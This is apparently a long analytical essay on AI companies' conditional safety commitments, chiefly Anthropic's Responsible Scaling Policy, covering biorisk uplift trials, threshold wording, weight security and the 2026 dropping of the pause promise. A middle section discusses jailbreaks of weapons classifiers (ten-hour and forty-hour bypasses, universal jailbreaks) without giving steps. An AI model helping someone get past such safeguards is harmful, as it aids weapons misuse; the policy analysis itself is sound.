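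The participants' own impressions support the same conclusion. Over the weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

#### How much the trial should change anyone's mind

A skeptic can read these figures as four successes against five and conclude that the fear was overblown. A pessimist can reply, mostly correctly, that so few people succeeded in either group that the trial would probably have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

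Suppose someone was 50 percent sure beforehand that AI doubled the odds and otherwise thought it made no difference. Assuming the trial had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, a null result was 64 percent likely if AI doubled the odds and 95 percent likely if it made no difference. After the null result, that person should be about 40 percent sure of the doubling, and someone who started at 10 percent should be at 7 percent. Eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 people should have moved both a little, but they still disagree. By a standard rough calculation, a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting the doubling would need about 900 people.

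There is some evidence, however, that these results did bring people together. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked superforecasters and subject experts to predict the outcome, and they expected 12 percent of people without AI to succeed and 27 percent of people with it. They expected too much of AI, unlike the forecasters who underestimated it on benchmarks. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

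This result is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much of it is due to the trial, because seeing other people's forecasts can also pull people towards the middle. It also fits the earlier arithmetic, in which failing to find the danger narrows the gap because the most worried people can lower their forecasts the most. A trial in which AI had clearly helped might have widened the gap.

#### Results about last year's models

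The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. Participants could use Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had activated its safeguards, so in a sense the trial tested that decision. But the results came nine months after the company had to decide. Two of the AI companies released newer models during the trial, and participants got access to one of them only four days before the trial ended.

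Much of this delay is hard to avoid. Researchers have to recruit and train people, cells take days to grow, and the tasks have to run for weeks because a real project would. Anthropic said the laboratory evidence it had sought was ambiguous for the same reason, since more powerful models were available by the time such studies were complete. A larger trial would give a clearer answer, but the model it tested would probably be even further out of date by the end.

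The failures in the trial may have been the kind that better models fix. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), working for the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI. They found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them. A 2026 model recommended the right pieces and method. They concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice, was not the only barrier for the novices, though many people had assumed it was.

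Better advice doesn't guarantee that a novice will succeed, and only another trial could show whether it helps. But a null result from 2025 is weak reassurance about the models of December 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from leading models.

### Hacking is easier to check

Evidence about hacking came faster than evidence about biological weapons and was harder to dispute. By 2026, AI models were finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which its maintainers then had to repair. A tester can check whether a flaw lets an attacker in by trying it on a copy of the program the same afternoon, without recruiting participants or growing cells, and a skeptic can repeat the attack. Nobody could responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

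Hacking also causes frequent, smaller harms, so defenders can see whether attacks are becoming more common or more skilful and adjust. A deliberate pandemic would be a single enormous event, and policymakers could not sensibly wait for several to measure the trend. People most want warning of this danger, but its warning signs are among the hardest to interpret.

When a commitment's trigger is hacking ability, optimists and pessimists who see a model break into a well-defended system have little left to argue about regarding that capability. They can still disagree about the safeguards, because the same model can help both attackers and the people trying to fix the flaws it finds.

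Clear evidence about hacking would not necessarily change anyone's view of extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* defines one of the 2023 cruxes as a breach that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. Whether this happened made almost no difference to either side's forecast of extinction. The concerned group's median was 21 percent either way, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The case for a rule about cyberattacks doesn't depend on this result, since an attack that injures 100 people is worth preventing for its own sake. But a company that expected such an attack to win support for its rules about loss of control would probably be disappointed.

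### From what a model can do to how much harm it does

Even a perfect test of a model leaves most of the risk unmeasured. To cause a pandemic with AI's help, a novice has to want to do it, get hold of the materials and equipment, follow the advice correctly over several months, avoid detection, and release something that spreads despite the public health response. A quiz measures only the quality of the advice. Hong and colleagues tested whether people could follow it, but they supplied a fully equipped laboratory and didn't ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

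According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters who studied the trial thought that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of an outbreak caused by people would be about double. That estimate would follow, for example, if such novices accounted for a quarter of the risk to begin with. Their contribution would grow fivefold and the rest would stay the same, giving 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2. Someone who thinks novices account for only 1 percent of the risk would expect the same result to raise the total by 4 percent. People with these two views could accept every measurement in the trial and still disagree about whether it called for urgent action.

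Experts using AI may be a greater worry than novices, and a trial with novices can't measure the risk they pose. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can increasingly do parts of biological design on their own, which lets a skilled user test far more designs than before. A model could therefore fail to help a beginner in the laboratory and still raise the risk by making a few capable people more productive. A commitment whose trigger mentions only novices would not take effect in that case.

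Capability measurements do little to resolve other parts of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A capability test supplies facts, but it takes a good deal of other evidence to support a causal claim, such as that better advice leads to more attacks. The test has no bearing on moral questions, such as how many useful answers a company should block to prevent one dangerous one.

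People can reduce some of this trouble by deciding what a result would mean before they see it. The forecasters did this when they linked a fivefold improvement to a doubling of the risk. Drafters of a commitment could likewise state, for instance, that safeguards become mandatory if AI at least doubles novices' success, and that an inconclusive trial counts as positive until a better one is available. Skeptics and pessimists would have to negotiate both terms, but neither side would yet know which of them the result would favour. Hong and colleagues had no such standard for their 1.4-fold estimate because, as they noted, there was no consensus on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful.

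## How the dispute moves to thresholds and safeguards

The rule "if a model is dangerous, adequate safeguards are required" is an incompletely specified agreement, and real policies have come close to it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Critics say that optimists and pessimists who sign such a rule have only moved their dispute to which models are dangerous, which risks are acceptable and who makes the final decision. The critics are largely right, but some of these narrower disputes have been easier to settle than the original one.

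### What counts as dangerous

Karnofsky's sample commitment on chemical and biological weapons specifies $50,000, six months and a 10 percent chance of success. It is more precise than most published policies, but an optimist and a pessimist could still interpret every term differently.

An attacker with more time and money can make more attempts, so they need less help with each one. A pessimist would want the rule to cover someone who keeps trying for two years, while an optimist might expect most would-be terrorists to give up after one failure. The pessimist would also think a 10 percent chance of success far too high a threshold if many people might try. The optimist expects very few to try and might set the threshold at 50 percent.

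Karnofsky left the level of damage open. Besides Covid-19, he mentions the 1918 flu, which by some estimates killed 2 percent of the world's population, and the Black Death, which killed 30 percent of Europe's. The level chosen also affects the test, because he suggests testing with one of the easiest weapons that could do that much damage. A lower level would include easier weapons, which a weaker model could help with.

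Published definitions of a catastrophe already differ widely. California's SB 53 counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. OpenAI's 2025 framework refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19, which killed millions of people.

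A simple model shows how much the resulting triggers could differ. In it, a weapon takes *n* hard steps, and the attacker, with the AI's help, gets each one right with probability *q*. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*^*n*)^*k*. The trigger fires when *q* is high enough for that chance to reach the agreed level. A middle reading uses ten hard steps, three attempts in six months and Karnofsky's 10 percent. The trigger then fires when the attacker gets 71 percent of individual steps right. The step and attempt counts are invented, as are the other numbers in the table.

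| Term | Pessimist's reading | Trigger fires at | Optimist's reading | Trigger fires at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's time and money | 12 attempts | 62% | 1 attempt | 79% |
| "Substantial chance" | 1% | 57% | 50% | 85% |
| "Catastrophic" damage | Easier weapon, 5 hard steps | 51% | Harder weapon, 20 hard steps | 85% |
| All three together | | 24% | | 97% |

Each change moves the trigger moderately, but together they move it a long way. If better models halved the failure rate on each step every six months, the pessimist's trigger would fire about 27 months before the optimist's. In the meantime, both could truthfully say they supported safeguards for any model that gave a terrorist a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe.

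The rule also needs a baseline. In Karnofsky's ideal experiment, a control group has search engines and textbooks but no AI model. Suppose 5 percent of the control group succeed and 12 percent of the people with the model do. Their success rate is above a 10 percent threshold, but the model has added only 7 percentage points, so a rule that required an increase of 10 points would not apply.

An optimist might prefer to compare a model with whatever an attacker could already get from a competitor. Under that comparison, only the first model with a given dangerous capability would count as dangerous, since later ones would add nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic rules this out for novel weapons by assuming a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's 2025 framework compares models with the tools available in 2021.

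### How the companies have reworded the weapons threshold

All three companies have rewritten their thresholds since their first policies, generally describing the attacker in more detail. None of the versions below gives a number for the chance of success.

| Company | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that substantially increases the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm (2023) | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage (2026) |
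| OpenAI | "Meaningfully improved assistance" that lets anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat (2023) | Meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that lets novices with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | A model that significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats (2024) | A model that gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" (2025) |

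Anthropic has also reworded its threshold for stronger attackers. The original version, added in March 2025, covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By July 2026 the threshold concerned a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses it if it can replace an expert whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred specialists worldwide. The new wording gives testers a much clearer idea of what to look for, but they still have to judge when a model can replace such an expert.

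Other revisions made the triggers less mechanical. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that passed at least half of a set of autonomy tasks would trigger stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation. It also replaced preset tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that preset tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

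One critic complained that an opaque internal process now decided whether the "if" was met, but suspected that Anthropic had been judging the risk informally all along. Another said the procedure was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Under version 3.4, these two still make the final decision, but they must share it with the board and with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. If their case for continuing relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the trust must also approve it.

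OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped the "low" and "medium" grades and kept "high" and "critical". It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had quietly narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. A model that looks harmless as sold may be dangerous after further training, so the choice of version to test can determine whether the commitment takes effect.

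Google DeepMind's first framework drew the opposite complaint, that it committed the company to too little. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety promises, called it weak and unambitious. In 2025 the company answered part of the criticism by recommending security levels for its thresholds, but it did not promise to meet them.

### Whether a jailbreak defence is good enough

Anthropic relies mainly on its classifiers to keep weapons advice from users. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky counts their resistance to jailbreaks as a partial success for the policy. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, decided whom to exempt, and made sure partners selling the models used the same protections. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result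 was worth the effort.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that anyone could still jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort. The attacker in Karnofsky's example has six months, or roughly 1,000 working hours, so a jailbreak would take about 1 percent of that time. Habryka thought Anthropic might well have met its ASL-3 commitment, but he objected that meeting it made no substantial difference to a serious attacker.

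Other readers disputed the ten-hour figure. Habryka had relied on a demonstration involving a chemical weapon, but a footnote in Anthropic's announcement limited the new protections to biological weapons. A member of the team behind the demonstration confirmed that the team had missed the footnote. The team had later found a way past the biological filters too, in about 40 hours, and Anthropic fixed the flaw after they reported it. Habryka said he might be wrong and would think about it more.

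Forty hours is still only 4 percent of the attacker's time. But an amateur would need answers to many questions, so the time spent on jailbreaking depends heavily on whether one jailbreak works for all of them. If each of 100 questions needed its own ten-hour jailbreak, the attacker would spend the whole six months on jailbreaking, compared with ten hours if a single jailbreak worked for everything.

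Habryka acknowledged that nobody had published a universal jailbreak that was easy to develop. The UK's AI Security Institute had produced a universal jailbreak, but it took many months of work. He thought jailbreaks for single questions were the relevant comparison, because a serious attacker could make their own. The 40-hour method is more worrying because it could extract information in a range of settings.

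Another reader pointed out that an attacker who sends many prompts in search of a jailbreak is easier to catch. If each prompt had a 1 percent chance of being detected, the company would catch about 95 percent of attackers who needed 300 prompts. A different reader asked whether a person without expertise could tell a working recipe from a plausible but useless one.

An optimist and a pessimist could accept all these facts and still disagree about the safeguard, because they have different attackers in mind. A 40-hour obstacle might stop most impulsive amateurs, and an optimist who expects few other attackers could reasonably call that adequate. A pessimist who fears one patient group would expect the same obstacle to delay that group by only a week.

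Version 3.4 contains two standards. Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It recommends that the whole industry make a strong case that attackers can't reliably and sustainably get around the protections. Habryka could accept that Anthropic meets the first standard but deny that it meets the second.

Anthropic has also set itself the more measurable goal of developing an internal method that could find jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. This should help Anthropic fix flaws before attackers find them, but it doesn't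 show how many hours a capable attacker would now need.

### Security against thieves and states

Anthropic's first policy said that ASL-3 security should make theft of a model's weights unlikely for attackers without state backing and expensive for states. Even people inside the company disagreed about which attackers this included. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees authorised to handle the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it left out sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without one of its main security projects, which slows the theft of very large files by limiting how fast data can leave its servers.

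On 14 May 2025, Anthropic resolved the ambiguity by choosing the lower standard, which excluded all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that large numbers of amateurs were more likely to get weapons advice through a jailbreak than through a stolen model, and that few employees would be capable of the theft. Later that month it announced that ASL-3 protections were in place. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who had favoured regulated RSPs, objected that the company had weakened the requirement just before declaring that it met it. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound, but it would have been more persuasive if the company had presented it a year earlier.

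Google DeepMind reasoned similarly in 2025. For models that could help attackers with few resources build weapons, it recommended only the second of RAND's five security levels, because such attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights themselves. In both cases, the kind of attacker described in the "if" also lowered the requirement in the "then". A pessimist would answer that these attackers don't need to steal the weights themselves, because a criminal group or a disgruntled employee could steal and publish them, and amateurs could then use the model without any safeguards.

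Preventing theft by states is much harder. Karnofsky says people generally understood Anthropic's higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, to require protection against state-backed thieves. RAND's highest level, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable states. He quotes RAND as saying that reaching SL5 "is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it would have a similar effect.

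Habryka had been saying for some time that Anthropic could not meet this requirement and would end up changing it. He recalls that nearly every employee he spoke to dismissed the objection, and that many told him to defer to Jason Clinton, the company's head of security. He thinks the misunderstanding also affected people outside Anthropic, because some who wanted America to beat China assumed that the companies could stop China from stealing the winning model. The size of this effect is uncertain, because one commenter who had discussed the highest security level with funders and policy researchers had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy.

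Another reader asked why the security was impossible when the US government already used Claude to process classified information. Others replied that the same weights were also stored in internet-connected data centres that served ordinary customers. Habryka estimated that confining the weights to servers secure against states would halt the company's frontier training for months, if not years. So the security is "not possible" partly because the company wants to keep selling its models and building new ones at full speed. An optimist may conclude that the requirement amounts to a ban, while many pessimists would say that a company unable to protect a dangerous model shouldn't build it.

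Version 3.4 no longer makes this security a condition of Anthropic's own development, in keeping with its removal of the pause commitment. For its highest threshold, it recommends that the industry reach a standard roughly equal to SL4, one level below RAND's highest. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects that might lead to much stronger security.

### What blank levels postponed

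Anthropic had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, but it had promised to define each level before its models reached the one below. It abandoned that promise in 2025, explaining that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels. The journalist Garrison Lovely accused the company of quietly backing away from its commitments when it released its first model under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. Version 3.4 goes further and calls lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It describes what a developer should be able to argue about a model's safety and leaves open how to argue it.

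Leaving some safeguards unspecified is defensible. A company that followed a detailed list from 2023 might have spent years on the wrong protections. Karnofsky thinks a list of safeguards makes sense where people understand the problem fairly well, as they do for ASL-3. For stronger models he would prefer something like drug regulation, in which the developer makes a case for safety and a regulator judges it.

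Leaving parts of the policy blank also made it easier to accept, for reasons that had little to do with uncertainty. A pessimist could imagine strict safeguards at ASL-4, and an optimist could imagine that the company would work out something sensible, so neither had to bargain with the other.

Karnofsky says that as Anthropic's models approached the higher thresholds, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. However, on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds required assessments "more subjective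 than we would like". Pressure can most easily distort subjective judgments, and outsiders have the most trouble checking them.

Some critics apply the "LeCun test" to a policy, which is whether it would still keep people safe if someone with Yann LeCun's views ran the company. LeCun is a leading AI researcher who doubts the catastrophic risks. A policy full of words like "adequate" fails, because a sincere skeptic could follow it exactly and do very little. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers flexibility the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. If he is right, the rewritten policy would fail the test because of how it was designed.

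Karnofsky replies that RSPs were never meant to reform a company where nobody values safety. He thinks they work because some employees take them seriously, and that nobody understands the risks well enough to write rules that would work without such people. That may be true, but it weakens the argument for broad appeal. If the "then" part of a commitment works only when the people interpreting it are already worried, a skeptic's agreement to it is worth much less than it seemed.

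### When a narrower dispute is easier to settle

Defenders of conditional commitments can fairly say that arguing about a threshold is better than arguing about doom. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, two months of argument hardly changed either side's forecast of catastrophe. In the one comment thread where people disagreed about jailbreaks, readers identified the wrong weapon, someone gave a better estimate, and Habryka admitted he might have been wrong. They could make this progress because the claim was about a particular defence and a number of hours.

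Precise promises also make small failures visible. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. If the company had promised only to test regularly, nobody could have identified the delay. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter deadline had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

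Anthropic, for example, has found it very hard to word its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In October 2024, one way to cross it was for effective computing power to grow about 1,000-fold in a year. Anthropic had estimated normal growth at 35-fold a year, so this was roughly two years of growth in one. In February 2026 the company described the condition as compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified that it meant doubling the rate of progress. The two differ because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

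In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while useful ideas become twice as hard to find. Progress then stays steady and the threshold isn't met, although half of that progress depends on AI. The company argued that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, and the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. A pessimist might answer that a company that depends this much on AI for its research already has reason to worry.

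Even so, the wording was precise enough for an outsider to check. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below the required factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. People who differ greatly about the danger of AI could argue usefully about that 1.5 percent gap because they had a definition, data and an independent reviewer.

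The next step was much harder to check. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that it did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, but Anthropic didn't identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects. It had also redacted forecasts that METR had seen, saying they might help competitors.

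Measurements of past progress are the easiest to audit, but they show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Forecasts can give earlier warning, but outsiders have to take more on trust. Drafters therefore usually have to trade off how early a trigger is against how easy it is to check.

Audits also work badly if the company can change the definition when a result is near. A revision may be an honest correction, as several of Anthropic's appear to be, but a reader who sees only the new wording can't tell whether the danger or the standard has changed. Anthropic's published changelog helps a good deal. It would help more if someone outside the company had to approve any change that made a trigger harder to meet.

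An evaluator can establish that a jailbreak takes 40 hours, or that a novice's chance of success has reached 8 percent. Better measurement won't settle whether 40 hours is long enough or 8 percent is low enough, because that depends on how much danger people should accept in order to have useful models.

Outsiders are gaining more access to the evidence. Amodei reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and he wants legislation to include them. Anthropic's policy also requires a full external review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. The reviewers must receive a version with only legally necessary redactions, and they may publish their disagreements. But Anthropic hasn't yet identified the models that led it to declare the threshold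 met, so it isn't clear which report will first need a review.

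## Whether the agreement held when commitments became costly

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause, before any of its models had triggered it. Its leaders expected to build models that would, and doubted that they could have the safeguards ready in time. Anthropic was the first company to adopt a conditional commitment and the first to remove the most demanding part of its own, even though its leaders took catastrophic risk seriously.

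### What version 3.0 removed

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will only "strive to advance" the second list.

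The list of commitments for Anthropic alone is fairly modest. According to Williams and Freund, the company will keep at least its ASL-3 protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. If a model could sabotage the training or release of its successors, Anthropic will describe what the model can do and how the company monitors it. It will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. Protection of model weights against states is now on the industry list instead. Anthropic also dropped a promise to make an affirmative case for safety once a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher.

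Williams and Freund point out that the starting position also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. This matters a great deal to a pessimist, because the weaker standard stays in force if nobody acts.

Anthropic replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and Risk Reports every three to six months. In the reports, the company assesses the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it decided to go ahead. If Anthropic concludes that the risk is unacceptably high, it can publish that conclusion and still proceed.

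Anthropic explained the change by comparing its hopes in 2023 with what had happened since. It had wanted its staff to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and thought this had worked. The ASL-3 protections proved feasible at reasonable cost. It had also wanted other companies to follow its example, and several did. Some built their own classifiers against biological weapons.

Anthropic's other hopes depended on governments. It had known that some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, might be beyond any single company, but it had expected that by then the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help. But the evidence on biological risk stayed ambiguous, and politicians turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic still thought government action was achievable, though it said this was "not something that is happening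 organically" as models crossed thresholds.

Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment on paper by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily. It declined because that "would undermine the intended spirit of the RSP", and even harsh critics gave it some credit for this. But the 2023 policy already required Anthropic to stop if safeguards were missing, so its difficulties with the higher levels explain why it might have had to pause, not why it should drop the promise to do so.

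Anthropic argued that if it stopped training models, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the company had made a U-turn.

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since, most recently in July. In the April revision, it made clear that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it thought appropriate, which any company can do without a policy. In February it had also given employees more ways to report possible violations. None of these changes restored the 2023 commitment, which had limited Anthropic's freedom not to pause.

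### The single line that had to do two jobs

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more fundamental reason than competition. He had come to think it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a company would one day cross. The line would have had to come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risks, but late enough that a campaign for global action had a realistic chance of succeeding.

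The ASL-3 decision shows how far apart those two points can be. Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low, and more than nine months later it still couldn't show that the risk was high. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow almost sixfold in nine months. A company that stopped at the earlier point would have fallen behind during those months, without the evidence to persuade anyone else to stop too. Waiting for the later point would have meant selling a possibly dangerous model all that time.

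Anthropic avoided this choice in 2025 because the safeguards were ready, so it could act on weak evidence without pausing. At the higher levels, where Karnofsky thought the necessary security was years away, acting on weak evidence would have meant a long pause.

He thought that if Anthropic paused alone, it would "look deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors recruit staff and raise money. He also argued that the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw, so a company that had dropped out might have less influence over a slowdown. He didn't rule out pausing alone in the future, and he had a private document describing when it might be right. But he doubted that anyone could turn those circumstances into a sound commitment, because so much depended on the political environment and on who would find the evidence compelling.

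This is a large retreat from the original idea. Suppose the right moment to stop depends on both whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether Congress is ready to listen. A capability threshold can then prompt a discussion about stopping but can't settle it, because tests of the model can detect only the ability.

Karnofsky treated the political environment mostly as something Anthropic had to adapt to. One reader, I.M.J. McInnis, replied that AI companies help create it, and that Dario Amodei could add to the political will for a pause by saying that one was possible and desirable. Williams and Freund made a similar point more mildly. They argued that if the real problem is that no company can realistically act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong regulation, and they thought its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for.

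They also thought a pause could itself have persuaded people, since a company that gives up revenue is more credible than one that publishes a warning and carries on. Karnofsky agreed that this could be true in some circumstances, but not in those of early 2026. Anthropic had never tried pausing, so neither side could cite a result.

Chris Painter of METR worried that without a threshold that can halt development, danger might slowly increase with no single moment that sets off an alarm. He welcomed the new reports and roadmap, but thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

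### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Habryka agreed that Anthropic should abandon the old policy, which he called "obviously unworkable". But he thought the company had broken a promise and should be held accountable. He recalled that on more than a dozen occasions, Anthropic employees had told him that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been clear and consistent over the years.

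Karnofsky said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators tested practices to build on, and create more agreement about the risks. None of this required ironclad commitments. He expected a new kind of policy to change drastically, as other large projects of his had. He also wished the original had not so strongly suggested that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone.

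Both men could find support in what Anthropic and Karnofsky had written:

| Text | Words that suggest a firm promise | Words that leave a way out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
| Karnofsky's essay, 2024 | "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" | Early commitments could let a company "cease adhering" if a developer outside the scheme was close to building stronger models |
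| Anthropic's policy, 2024–25 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" | If a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" |
| Anthropic's announcement, 2026 | Some safeguards apply "regardless of what others do" | The roadmap contains "public goals" instead of "hard commitments" |

The escape clauses weaken the claim that Anthropic had promised to pause unconditionally, but they were narrower than the change it eventually made. The example in the first version was a "clearly bad actor" so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent. The broader clause of October 2024 applied only if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US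 government to regulate.

Anthropic did not invoke that clause in version 3.0. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic was now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first, unless other companies had explicitly committed not to reach them. He thought people could fairly have read the old exception as an emergency measure, but not as a rule that Anthropic would hold back only if everyone else did.

In 2023, an anonymous critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. After the rewrite, he said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka answered that a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, since they could change the policy if they didn't.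 Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's comment out of context. But Thomas also said that the first policy and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and counted himself among those responsible.

The timing also counts against Anthropic. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and according to Thomas, staff had been discussing something like it since January. Anthropic issued the version with the words "public commitment" that May. The proposal wasn't a company decision until the board approved it, shortly before the announcement. But people outside the company relied on the promise for about a year after the employee leading work on the policy started trying to remove it.

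This disagreement had been easy to miss because nobody had to act on it. Mowshowitz wrote that many people worried about extinction had seen the policy as a compromise, in which Anthropic could acceptably continue now because it was ready to stop later. They had softened their opposition in return for a promise that Anthropic understood differently, or at least came to treat differently.

Hubinger once thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause. By April 2026, the probability on the prediction market for that question was about zero.

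#### Whether breaking the promise was better than keeping it

Almost nobody argued that Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. Habryka wanted the company to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not because of the old policy. He thought that if the policy were the reason, Anthropic would look as if it had accidentally committed itself to leaving the race and wanted to hold everyone else back.

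Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to the rewrite at first, then became more positive. They compared three choices. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency in return, which they thought was best.

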